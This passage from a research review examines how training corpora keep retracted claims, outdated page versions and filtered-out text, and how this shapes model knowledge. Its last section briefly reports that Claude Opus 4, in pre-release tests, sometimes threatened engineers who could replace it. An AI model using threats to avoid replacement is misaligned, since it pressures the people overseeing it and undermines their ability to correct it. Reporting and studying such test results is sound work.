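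The percentages from the fine-tuning experiments should therefore not be applied to pretraining. Still, a warning placed apart from a claim plausibly teaches a model little about whether the claim is true. That would matter most for claims that appear in thousands of documents and that few writers have rebutted directly.

### Missing notices and unlearned notices

Thelwall and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT didn't mention retractions because it failed to connect a notice with the article's title and abstract. They thought it unlikely that the model lacked the information, because the notices are on the public web. That reason is weak, since a great deal of public text never reaches a corpus. The peS2o search suggests that missing notices are common for ordinary papers, which may explain the silence about them. For Thelwall's 161 famous articles, whose retractions probably received wide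 coverage, a failure to make the connection seems more likely.

A search of an open corpus could tell them apart. OLMo 3 would suit the purpose because its pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, is public. A researcher could take several hundred papers that journals retracted well before the corpus ends, each with a claim that can be put as a question. For each paper, the researcher would count:

- documents that state the claim, including copies of the paper, press reports and later citations;
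- documents that mention the retraction, found by searching for the title, the authors or either DOI near words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn";
- documents that deny the claim in the same sentence that states it.

The researcher would then ask the model, in several wordings, whether the claim is true and, separately, whether the journal retracted the paper.

| Notices in the corpus | Model's answers | Likely explanation |
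|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts the claim, does not report the retraction | The notice is missing |
| Many | Accepts the claim, does not report the retraction | The model did not learn the notice |
| Many | Accepts the claim, reports the retraction when asked about the paper | The model learned the notice but did not connect it with the claim |

The case in the last row is a real possibility. In rough early experiments, Mayne and colleagues found some models that repeated a retracted paper's finding when asked about its subject, but mentioned the retraction when asked about the paper itself.

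Famous papers would complicate the comparison because they have more retraction notices but also more repetitions of the claim. The researcher should therefore compare papers with similar numbers of claim documents but different numbers of notices. If missing notices are the main problem, recognition should rise steeply as notices become more common. If recognition stays low even for papers with dozens of notices, adding more is unlikely to help. The researcher could confirm the result with continued pretraining, by adding notices for only a random half of the papers and then asking the questions again about all of them.

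Gracia proposes giving each document a field that links to any retraction notice, so that corpus builders can drop, replace or flag the text. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that flagging is the weakest of these options. Dropping retracted papers by DOI is simple and removes the longest statement of each claim, but it leaves press reports and later citations in the corpus.

### Checking at the time of the question

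Models handle a retraction much better when the text they are given includes the warning. Three articles in Thelwall's sound set turned out to be retracted, and their titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text, the models identified them in eight of nine attempts. Gracia found the same with corrected laws. When five models saw the original and corrected wording side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, which is about chance. Once Gracia dated each version and labelled the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

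A chatbot could catch most retracted papers by looking up each paper in a retraction database before citing it. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024) describes many databases as inconsistent in marking retractions, but by October 2026 OpenAlex, a free index of research, had flagged 392 of Gracia's 397 retracted papers. That sample came from the Retraction Watch database, so it can't show how many retractions both Retraction Watch and OpenAlex miss.

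The AI tools available in mid-2025 did not reliably check whether an article had been retracted. For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles. They asked each tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the retracted article, say whether the journal had retracted it, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for eight articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed specifically for research, did not get all five right for any article. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on their own databases, which are not updated often enough. Newer versions may do better.

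Finding the right document may not be enough either. *DRNoise* (2026) tested research agents, which search for and compare many documents before answering. A single plausible but false document could lead them to the wrong conclusion on tasks they had previously solved, sometimes after they had retrieved the decisive evidence against it. An agent that finds one retraction notice and ten papers repeating the claim could fail in the same way.

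Checking a paper's retraction status also requires knowing which paper to check. If someone asks whether green coffee extract reduces obesity and the model answers from its training without naming a study, the system has no DOI to look up and would first have to find the research behind the answer.

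## Deleted and revised pages

If a web page is deleted before any crawler visits it, no training corpus contains it. If Common Crawl has already saved the page, the text stays in the old crawl, and a model can learn a claim that its author has withdrawn. Correcting a page has a similar result, because the archive keeps the old version alongside the new one, often in more copies. Researchers have measured how quickly pages disappear and how far models lag behind the current text of Wikipedia, but none seem to have traced a particular model belief to a deleted page.

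### How much disappears

The most widely quoted figures come from the Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024). Pew took about 90,000 pages from Common Crawl for each year from 2013 to 2023 and tried to open them in October 2023. It also checked links on news sites, government sites and Wikipedia, and tracked a sample of Twitter posts.

| What they checked | Sample | What had gone |
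|---|---|---|
| Web pages from 2013 to 2023 | Just under 1 million | 25% overall, 38% of those from 2013, 8% of those from 2023 |
| Links from news pages to other sites | 500,000 pages on 2,063 sites | 5% of links; 23% of pages had at least one dead link |
| Links on government pages | About 500,000 pages | 6% of links; 21% of pages had at least one dead link |
| References in English Wikipedia | 50,000 articles | 11% of references; 54% of articles had at least one dead reference |
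| Twitter posts from March and April 2023 | Nearly 5 million | 18% by mid-June |

These figures are conservative because the researchers counted a page as gone only if opening it returned one of nine error codes that leave little doubt. They did not look for content drift, in which an address still works but the text has changed. But a dead address doesn't necessarily mean that anyone withdrew a claim, because companies close and sites reorganise their pages. The study doesn't separate these cases from deliberate removals.

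The researchers drew the main sample from Common Crawl, so Common Crawl had already saved every page in it. The 25% therefore refers to pages that vanished from the web but survive in the archive, where a corpus builder can still use them. It doesn't measure how many pages vanished before any crawler reached them.

The Twitter figures show that loss better because the researchers collected posts as people published them. About 3% disappeared within a day and 10% within a week. Of the posts that disappeared during the study, half were gone within six days. A crawler that visited every address once in 30 days would have a one-in-five chance of catching a post that lasted six days. This is an extreme case, since most web pages probably last longer than tweets.

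Sawood Alam later checked Pew's 5.4 million addresses against the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved pages. Alam's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (Internet Archive, 2026) reports that 26% of the addresses were dead, including 16% that the Wayback Machine had saved and 10% that it had not. The post's summary gives the share of dead pages rescued as roughly 15%, but the figures in its table work out to about 62%.

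Of the million general pages, 27% were dead. The Wayback Machine had copies of 13% but not of the other 14%. Those uncopied pages are still in Common Crawl, where the sample came from, so a model may have trained on them even though readers can no longer find them live or in the Wayback Machine.

In early 2025, according to the Internet Archive, the US government took down many federal pages about health, education and science, along with the entire web presence of its foreign aid agency, USAID. Many of those pages had been online for years, so crawlers had time to save them. A model trained on the old crawls could describe USAID's programmes as if they were still running.

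### Why old versions outlast new ones

Deleting or correcting a page affects only later crawls. Common Crawl's archive holds 194.9 billion page captures going back to 2008, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). Many of these are repeat visits, and *Krutrim LLM* (2024) estimates that CCBot had already fetched about two-thirds of the pages in a typical crawl.

Suppose CCBot saves a page at a steady rate. An error stands on the page for *a* years, and the corpus ends *b* years after the owner corrects it. The share of saved copies that contain the error is

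*a / (a + b)*

If a page went online at the start of 2013 and changed at the start of 2023, 10 of every 12 copies (83%) in a corpus that runs to the end of 2024 would be the old version. The newest version of a regularly updated page has always had the least time to be copied.

The real imbalance is probably worse, because CCBot rarely returns to old articles and may not fetch a correction for years. Site owners who copied the uncorrected text also have little reason to change it.

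### One correction and three copies

Suppose a regional newspaper reports in January that a hospital will close in May, but the correct month is October. In February the newspaper changes the month and adds a 25-word note about the correction. Common Crawl saves three copies of the article.

| Crawl | Site | Closing month in the text |
|---|---|---|
| January | The newspaper | May (wrong) |
| February | The newspaper | October (right) |
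| March | A site that copied the January version | May (wrong) |

If the original article has 600 words, it contains 596 overlapping runs of five words. Changing one word alters five of these runs, and the note adds 25. The two versions therefore share 591 of 626 distinct runs, or 94%, and FineWeb's software would almost certainly treat them as duplicates if it compared them. But it compares documents only within a single crawl, so whether a corpus keeps both versions depends on its builder's rule for removing duplicates.

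| Rule for near-copies | What stays in the corpus |
|---|---|
| Compare within each crawl, as FineWeb does | All three copies, two of them wrong |
| Compare across all crawls and keep one at random | One copy, wrong two times out of three |
| Compare across all crawls and keep the latest | The March copy, which is wrong |

Some newer corpora use the last rule. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies, and *K2-V2* (2025) also prefers recent documents to older ones. This is an improvement for a page that nobody has copied, since it would keep the newspaper's corrected version. It fails here, where others have copied the page, because the crawl date records when CCBot fetched the text, not when somebody wrote it.

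The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes recording how many crawls and how many sites contain each document, as signs of longevity and breadth. If a builder weighted documents by these counts, the wrong closing date would get extra weight for having appeared in two crawls and on two sites.

If the newspaper had deleted the article in February instead of correcting it, only the January and March copies would exist. All three rules would then leave the wrong month in the corpus, with no correction from the newspaper.

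### The date that a model's knowledge reflects

Developers usually state a cutoff, the date on which a model's training data ends. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested whether models reflect a source as it stood on that date. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well a model predicted the text of each version.

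Their measure was perplexity. If a model gives the *i*-th token of a text the probability *pᵢ*, the perplexity over *N* tokens is

*exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)*

A low value means the model predicted the text well, which is likely if it trained on the same wording. Cheng and colleagues scored the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the most extreme scores and averaged the rest for each month. They called the month with the lowest average the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

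For models trained on the Pile, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the copy of Wikipedia in that corpus. RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model trained on it best fitted the articles as they stood in mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues then searched the corpora for text that closely matched any version of the articles. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found in RedPajama were versions from before 2023, and most had come in through Common Crawl. Even a new crawl contains old Wikipedia text, presumably because other sites copied the articles years ago and never updated them. The builders of RefinedWeb excluded wikipedia.org, but the corpus still contained Wikipedia articles from other sites.

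Removing duplicates didn't solve the problem. C4's builders tried to keep only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, yet Cheng and colleagues found two documents in it that differed only in their spaces and line breaks. Deduplication could also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile's builders deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When a later version of the corpus dropped the repeats, older articles from Common Crawl made up a larger share of it, and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

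This is strong evidence that old text dominates some corpora and that models reflect it, but weaker evidence about models' beliefs. Most of an article's wording stays the same from month to month, so a model can predict the 2019 version best and still correctly name the winner of a 2022 election. The most heavily edited articles are also unusual, and an article that hardly changes would give a model little outdated text to learn.

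### Cutoffs measured with questions

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested models on facts instead of wording. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, checked them by hand, and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the events happened. The same language model scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and they used a statistical method to find the dates at which the scores dropped.

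| Model | Cutoff stated by the company | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between its two drops in score, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such models were trained mainly on data up to early 2023 and given a smaller update later. But Gemma and models from Moonshot and Mistral also show a drop in the last week of February 2023, and four companies are unlikely to have ended their main training data within days of each other. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in web data that all four used, seems a better explanation.

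Post-training also affects these scores. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer nearly half of the questions in the middle period, which doesn't show that it lacked the facts. People had also had less time to write about the later events when the companies collected their data. So the results are good evidence that a model can have less information about the year before its stated cutoff than the cutoff suggests, but they don't identify the cause.

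### When a model has learned both versions

A model that gives an outdated answer may also have learned the new fact. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four open base models on 8,746 changes of office, such as a company appointing a new chief executive or a country electing a new president. When asked who holds the post, the models gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one in 53% to 54% of cases. That is close to the 50% expected by chance when comparing two names, and the models had probably learned little about many of the posts.

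Hossain and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where a model gave the newer name a reasonable probability once the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of these, the model had learned both names but ranked the outdated one higher when the question had no date. Putting a date at the start of the question switched the answer to the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts.

This could be because models saw the older name more often, since it had more years to appear in web text. Hossain and colleagues tested that explanation only indirectly, because they did not count the names in any training corpus. This kind of outdated answer can also occur when no page has been deleted, since an old news report that correctly names the president of 2018 can stay online indefinitely.

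Models don't always know older versions of a text better than newer ones. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models' accuracy on superseded medical guidelines was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones. The questions about old guidelines named a year, and recalling what a particular year's document recommended may be harder than knowing current practice. Still, if old text always dominated a model's knowledge, the models should have been more accurate on the old guidelines.

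Looking up the current version helps only if the model uses it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), two Qwen models sometimes gave the outdated answer even though the prompt included both the old statement and its replacement. The test used invented records from an agent's memory, so it is weak evidence of how often a chatbot with web search would make the same mistake.

There is separate evidence that pages vanish, that archives keep them, that corpora contain old versions, and that models sometimes give old facts instead of current ones. None of these experiments shows that deleting a page, or failing to delete its old copies, gave a model a particular belief, so the connection between these steps is still an inference. A direct test would ask an open model about claims that now survive only in old crawls, and compare its answers with those of a model trained without those pages.

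A model that repeats a withdrawn claim has not necessarily trained on a page containing it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers deleted passages that a model had memorised from its training data, then retrained it from scratch. The new model could still complete some of them word for word, about 1% under a very strict filter. Many were simple sequences that it could work out from similar text.

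### Publishers block the Internet Archive

To find withdrawn claims for such a test, researchers need dated copies of pages from before and after the change. The Wayback Machine is the obvious source, but a growing number of news publishers disallow its crawlers. Deck and Tameez (2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*) found 241 news sites in January whose robots.txt files disallowed at least one of the Archive's crawlers, and 382 in May. Of these, 342 were local outlets, and 93% were in the United States.

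The increase partly reflects better counting. For the May figure, Deck and Tameez added crawler names and checked some sites missing from the database they used in January. They also counted sites that refuse a crawler name the Archive says it doesn't use, so some of the 382 sites may have tried to block the Archive and failed.

Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Internet Archive after losing access to the originals. *The New York Times* objected that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. The newspaper blocks the Archive's crawlers directly as well as in robots.txt. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* reports that *The Guardian* was worried about the Archive's API, which it saw as an obvious route for AI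 companies. Publishers also block the Archive because they want to sell their back catalogues as training data, according to The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026).

Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, replied in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that these concerns were "understandable, but unfounded". He wrote that the Archive limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for scraping, but he gave no figures on how much scraping it detects or stops. He also wrote that blocking the Archive deprives journalists and researchers of part of the historical record. No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. This supports Graham only weakly, because publishers can't see who downloads pages from the Archive.

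Refusing the Archive's crawlers mainly makes later changes to an article harder to detect. If a newspaper quietly rewrites an article in 2026 and a model's account differs from the new version, a researcher without an earlier copy can't tell whether that account is fabricated or matches the original article. Common Crawl could supply the missing copy for some sites, but the *Times* blocks its crawler too.

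## Text lost in extraction and quality filtering

CCBot can save an entire page without any of its text reaching a language model. Baack reports that Common Crawl deliberately leaves even hate speech in its archive, because some researchers want to study it, and expects corpus builders to do their own filtering. Audits have measured which kinds of text and which groups of people are most affected, but there is much less evidence about how these losses change a model's beliefs.

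### Extraction programs

Corpus builders usually extract the text of every page with a single program. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of program matters. They ran Resiliparse (used for DCLM), Trafilatura (used for FineWeb) and jusText (used for Nvidia's Nemotron-CC) on the same raw pages, then applied DCLM's filters to each result.

Of the pages that survived filtering with at least one extraction program, only 39% survived with more than one. The quality classifier scores the extracted text, so a leftover menu or a missing paragraph can move a page across the cut-off. For 7.6% of domains with at least 50 surviving pages, one program accounted for at least 80% of those pages, so the coverage of these sites depended heavily on the choice of program.

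The programs differ in how well they preserve tables, though builders have tended to treat them as interchangeable because models trained on the three versions scored about the same on general language tests. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture in which a fifth of the text came from pages with tables, then asked them questions about Wikipedia tables. The model scored 11.9% with Resiliparse, 3.7% with Trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText, while a model trained without the added pages scored 1.1%. JusText generally deletes tables, and Trafilatura can lose the contents of their cells, so a corpus may keep a reporter's comments on a table but lose its numbers.

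*AICC* (2025) gives examples of Trafilatura dropping mathematical formulas and stripping indentation from code. The developers of a competing program chose them, so the examples don't show how common these failures are. Better extraction can't recover text that a page loads with scripts, because CCBot never saves it.

### PDFs

Most builders of open corpora ignored PDFs for years, although governments and researchers publish much of their work in that format. PDFs make up only about 0.6% of recent crawls, and they are hard to convert because they store instructions for drawing characters at particular positions rather than paragraphs in order. *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens that Hugging Face, which also built FineWeb, made from PDFs. Its largest sources include regulators, legislatures, courts, scientific archives and a site with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing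 records.

Many of the PDFs in Common Crawl are incomplete. In one 2023 crawl, the old file limit of 1 MiB cut off 25.6% of PDFs but only about 2% of HTML pages. Hugging Face tried to re-download 303 million incomplete files and obtained usable copies of 137 million (45%). The success rate was much lower for older crawls because many of their links were dead.

Counting files understates the loss, because the limit cuts off the longest documents. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured the lost text in 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl for which complete copies exist. The limit had cut off 23% of the files, but those files held 63% of the text. Foppiano, who works for Common Crawl, then cut the complete files at the same point and tried to read the fragments with two programs. If *E* is the share of all text in the cut-off files and *r* is the share of it that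 a program recovers, the loss is

*E(1 − r)*

One program recovered 11.4% of the text from the fragments and the other recovered 1.4%, so about 56% to 62% of all the text in the collection was lost. The loss is easy to miss because one program opened 98.9% of the fragments without an error but found no text in 72.4% of them.

Under the newer limit of 5 MiB, the crawler would still cut off documents containing 30% of the text in these files. The figure for current crawls may differ, since Foppiano used file sizes from 2021. Even so, longer documents are clearly more likely to be cut off. For example, a two-page leaflet about a hospital closure is likely to survive, while the 200-page official review behind it may not.

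Converting PDFs can also add false text. Hugging Face used a vision model to read scanned pages, and for some blank or mostly graphic pages the model generated fluent paragraphs that had no basis in the page. This affected about 0.1% of pages, and the company used a second model to find and remove them.

### One page and three filters

Suppose a clinic at the hospital publishes this short page:

```
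Riverside Clinic moves in May
Monday: 9 to 5
Thursday: 9 to 1
The clinic is moving because the hospital is closing.
It gives free advice on safe sex and contraception.
You do not need an appointment.
I have been a nurse here for 20 years.
People be asking me where they should go.
```

C4 removes any page that contains any word on its banned list, regardless of context. The list includes "sex", so the filter removes medical advice that uses the word along with pornography.

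If the clinic had written only "contraception", C4's rules on length and punctuation would apply next. These drop every line that has fewer than three words or lacks final punctuation, so the headline and the opening hours would disappear. Five sentences would remain, the minimum for keeping a page. A model could learn from the remaining text that the clinic is moving, but not that the move is in May. FineWeb's three added rules would keep every line, since five of the eight end in punctuation and only three are shorter than 30 characters. Small changes in such rules can remove whole kinds of text. For example, Hugging Face says that a rule against curly brackets removed many pages containing computer code.

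A quality classifier gives the page a score. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 was a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a text comes from a "good" collection:

*P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)))*

Here *xᵢ* is how often a word or short phrase occurs, and *b* is a constant. The weight *wᵢ* is positive if the phrase indicates the good collection and negative if it indicates ordinary web text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and applied it to opinion articles in school newspapers. Scores were about five percentage points lower for articles that used "I", "we" or "you", and about nine points lower for each halving of length. The clinic's page is short and has a nurse speaking in the first person, so it would probably score badly.

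The clinic's page would probably fail FineWeb-Edu's filter too, because it is useful to patients but doesn't teach a subject. Hugging Face had a language model rate about half a million FineWeb extracts from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that the classifier scores at 3 or higher.

### What the classifiers look for

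Each classifier depends on someone's choice of good text. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists the choices behind several older filters, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe newer ones they used for Apertus.

| Filter | Text that scores well |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Resembles Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts |
| LLaMA and RedPajama | Resembles the pages that Wikipedia cites |
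| CCNet, an early Common Crawl pipeline | Easy to predict for a small model trained on Wikipedia |
| FineWeb-Edu | Useful for teaching, in a language model's judgement |
| FineWeb-HQ | Structured and rich in knowledge |
| DCLM | Gives instructions or answers questions, in Hugging Face's interpretation |

Hugging Face rated PDFs with a prompt that measures educational value only for teaching from primary school to grade school. Text with concepts too advanced for those pupils can't earn the top points, so a specialist report on hospital mortality could lose points for being difficult.

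None of these classifiers learned to recognise true statements. Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of GPT-3's filter on about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference in the scores. If newer filters behave the same way, they won't offset the shift towards unreliable outlets that selective blocking may cause.

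Some filters favour sites that now refuse crawlers. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of FineWeb-Edu pages from the million most visited sites, more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 blocked Common Crawl's crawler from those same pages. But the researchers found no sign that FineWeb as a whole was becoming less educational. The share of its tokens that passed FineWeb-Edu's filter rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then.

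### Who the filters remove

The best-known audit of a word list is *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, which compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English, 32% in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 31% of the removed documents belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics, and mentions of sexual orientation were especially likely to trigger removal.

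The dialect figures are uncertain because they come from a classifier trained on tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to check documents that this classifier had labelled African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the documents with the lowest confidence scores, but in only 23.0% of those with the highest. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The 42% therefore partly reflects the removal of pages about hip hop from C4.

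Deas and colleagues also ran the classifier on newer corpora. It labelled 0.03% of FineWeb's documents as African American English, 0.01% of DCLM's and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, so FineWeb-Edu's educational filter appears to have cut the share by a factor of about 30. When they ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text, 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to White Mainstream English. The lower scores may reflect genre rather than dialect, because people use African American English more in songs and social media posts than in tutorials. A cleaner test would score the same article in both dialects.

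Gururangan and colleagues used 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers to partly separate the effect of writers' backgrounds from that of subject. GPT-3's filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas, but the individual effects were modest. Doubling local home values added about one percentage point, and a fully urban county scored about seven points above a fully rural one. Subject mattered more. Opinion articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above those about food.

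Lucy and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. They used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify who ran them, then applied ten filters to another page from each site. One filter, the set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law. Among individuals, it removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors'. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia. Many of the pages with low scores relied on pictures, so the text left over was mostly product names and measurements.

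Whether filtering removes a larger share of the text about women or about men depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked for named people in web text. C4's word list removed 4.2% of sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. For the same groups, a quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit removed 33.1% for women and 44.6% for men. The paper concludes that filters affect women most, and the results for the word list and the toxicity classifiers support this. But the quality filter removed far more text, and by the paper's figures it would raise women's share of the named people from about 21% to 25%. The sample includes only people with Wikipedia pages.

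A follow-up audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they are not removal rates. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged. This is good evidence that the filters make many mistakes. However, Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the rate for all flagged text could be different.

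Stranisci and Hardmeier also reviewed 55 technical reports on language models. They found no mention of a filtering strategy for harmful content in the reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, so outsiders can't tell whether these audits apply to those models.

### Small languages

Even a very accurate language classifier can remove most of the pages in a small language. Suppose the web has 1,000 pages in the language and 1 billion in English. If the classifier wrongly assigns one English page in 100,000 to the small language, it adds 10,000 English pages, ten times the number of genuine ones. Corpus builders set strict thresholds to keep such errors out, but these also exclude genuine pages.

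Hugging Face chose the thresholds for FinePDFs by having a language model check 20,000 samples per language. It then looked for the threshold with the highest F-beta score:

*Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)*

*P* is precision, the share of accepted documents that are in the language. *R* is recall, the share of the language's documents that the classifier accepts. Hugging Face set *β* to 0.1, which gives precision far more weight. A threshold with 95% precision and 20% recall would score 0.92, while one with 90% precision and 90% recall would score 0.90. Choosing the higher-scoring threshold would make the corpus slightly cleaner but exclude four-fifths of the language's documents. Hugging Face set a minimum recall of only 10%.

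For a few languages, including Dagbani, a language spoken in Ghana, no threshold met the requirements. Hugging Face stopped listing them as separate languages and moved their documents to an "unknown" category. The text is still there, but a developer who wants to train a model on Dagbani can't find it by its label.

Lucy and colleagues found that language filters can also remove English writing from countries where English is not the main language, because the filters treat each page as having only one language. For example, they could remove the English text from the website of a Moroccan clinic that writes in both English and French.

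### Why builders filter anyway

Much of the discarded text is worthless for training. Hugging Face found many "bait" PDFs, which offer a free book but contain keywords and perhaps a few real pages. A developer can train on only a limited number of tokens, so spam takes the place of more useful text.

Filtering clearly improves test scores for a given amount of training. Penedo and colleagues found that training on FineWeb-Edu raised their small model's MMLU score. Hugging Face repeated the result with PDFs, training models of 1.67 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens from different versions of its PDF corpus. The best educational filter discarded 93.5% of the text, yet the model trained on the remainder did better than the one trained on unfiltered text. Training on the finished educational corpus also gave better results than training on a recent version of Nemotron-CC.

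But these results depend on what the tests measure. A second educational filter, which rewarded expert analysis and advanced research, was hardly better than no filter. Hugging Face suggests this may be because none of its tests required expert knowledge. It also got its best scores by deleting every table from the PDFs, which would remove much of the data in official reports. It suspected that this was partly because only two of its tests needed tables, so it kept the intact tables and cleaned or removed only the broken ones.

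Developers can also recover some of the lost text at little expense. Li and colleagues compared two ways to get more text from the same crawl. Loosening DCLM's filter yielded 650 billion tokens, and a model trained on them scored 47.4% on MMLU. Combining the pages that survived filtering under each of the three extraction programs yielded 662 billion tokens and a score of 50.8%. The original strict filter led to a higher score, 52.9%, but kept only 386 billion tokens, so a developer who needs more text than that would do better to add extraction programs than to loosen the filter.

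### Effects on beliefs and norms

Training experiments show that filtering changes what models can do, beyond the large differences on table questions. Gururangan and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which aggressive use of GPT-3's filter made models worse at downstream tasks. According to Stranisci and colleagues' summary of *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024), removing toxic text made models less likely to produce unsafe text but lowered their benchmark scores. Stranisci and Hardmeier add that the models became worse at recognising toxic text. A model may therefore learn to avoid insults without learning to judge which remarks are insulting.

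The evidence about attitudes towards groups of people is weaker. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* put 294,000 questions to a model pretrained on C4. Each question asked the model to choose between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to associate "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from *The New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so a filter that changed the mix of sources could change the association. But the paper did not test this by training a model on a different mix, and it states that it has not shown a causal link.

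The audits suggest ways filtering might affect what a model believes. FineWeb-Edu contains many explanations of how a vaccine works and probably far fewer accounts of what it was like to get one. A model trained on it might give the official advice as well as a model trained on less filtered text, but be worse at predicting why people ignore that advice. It might also treat dialect as a sign of ignorance, because so little of the knowledgeable writing in its training data is in dialect.

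Researchers could test this by training matched models on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and asking both about these subjects. They would also need a third model, trained on FineWeb text with the same mix of topics as FineWeb-Edu. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether an answer changed because the filter removed a subject or because it removed informal writing about that subject.

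## What models read about AI and its risks

Newspaper reporting on the dangers of AI is probably becoming scarcer in new open corpora, while forum posts, preprints, company announcements and fiction mostly remain. This is an inference from which sites block crawlers, because no audit seems to have counted documents about AI risk by source. Experiments show that text about AI changes how small models expect an AI to behave. No one has tested whether it also changes the probability models assign to an AI catastrophe.

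### Which writing is likely to stay

Newspapers sell their text, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than half of the outlets rated most accurate block OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. People who post preprints, or who argue on LessWrong, a forum for much of the debate about AI safety, mostly want readers and gain little from refusing crawlers. AI companies have little reason to keep their announcements out of a corpus. Even if fiction publishers refuse crawlers, a corpus can still include plot summaries, reviews and fan sites that describe how HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills members of its crew.

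Suppose 1,000 documents about AI risk appear in a year, and 300 of them are articles from reputable newspapers. If a new corpus leaves out 48.3% of those articles (the share of reputable sites that refused CCBot in May 2025) and keeps everything else, the newspapers' share falls from 30% to 18%. The 30% starting share is invented because nobody has measured the real one.

Older reporting survives in earlier crawls, so the gap mostly affects recent events. In tests before its 2025 release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers after learning that they could replace it (Euronews, 2026). A model trained on a new open corpus may learn about those tests mainly from forum discussions and Anthropic's own posts.

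Forums repeat much of what newspapers report, perhaps with a different emphasis. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If the people most familiar with AI safety also write most of the forum posts about it, a corpus that relies on forums will make AI experts as a group look more worried than they are. Reporters may be more likely to quote a sceptic, though nobody seems to have studied this.

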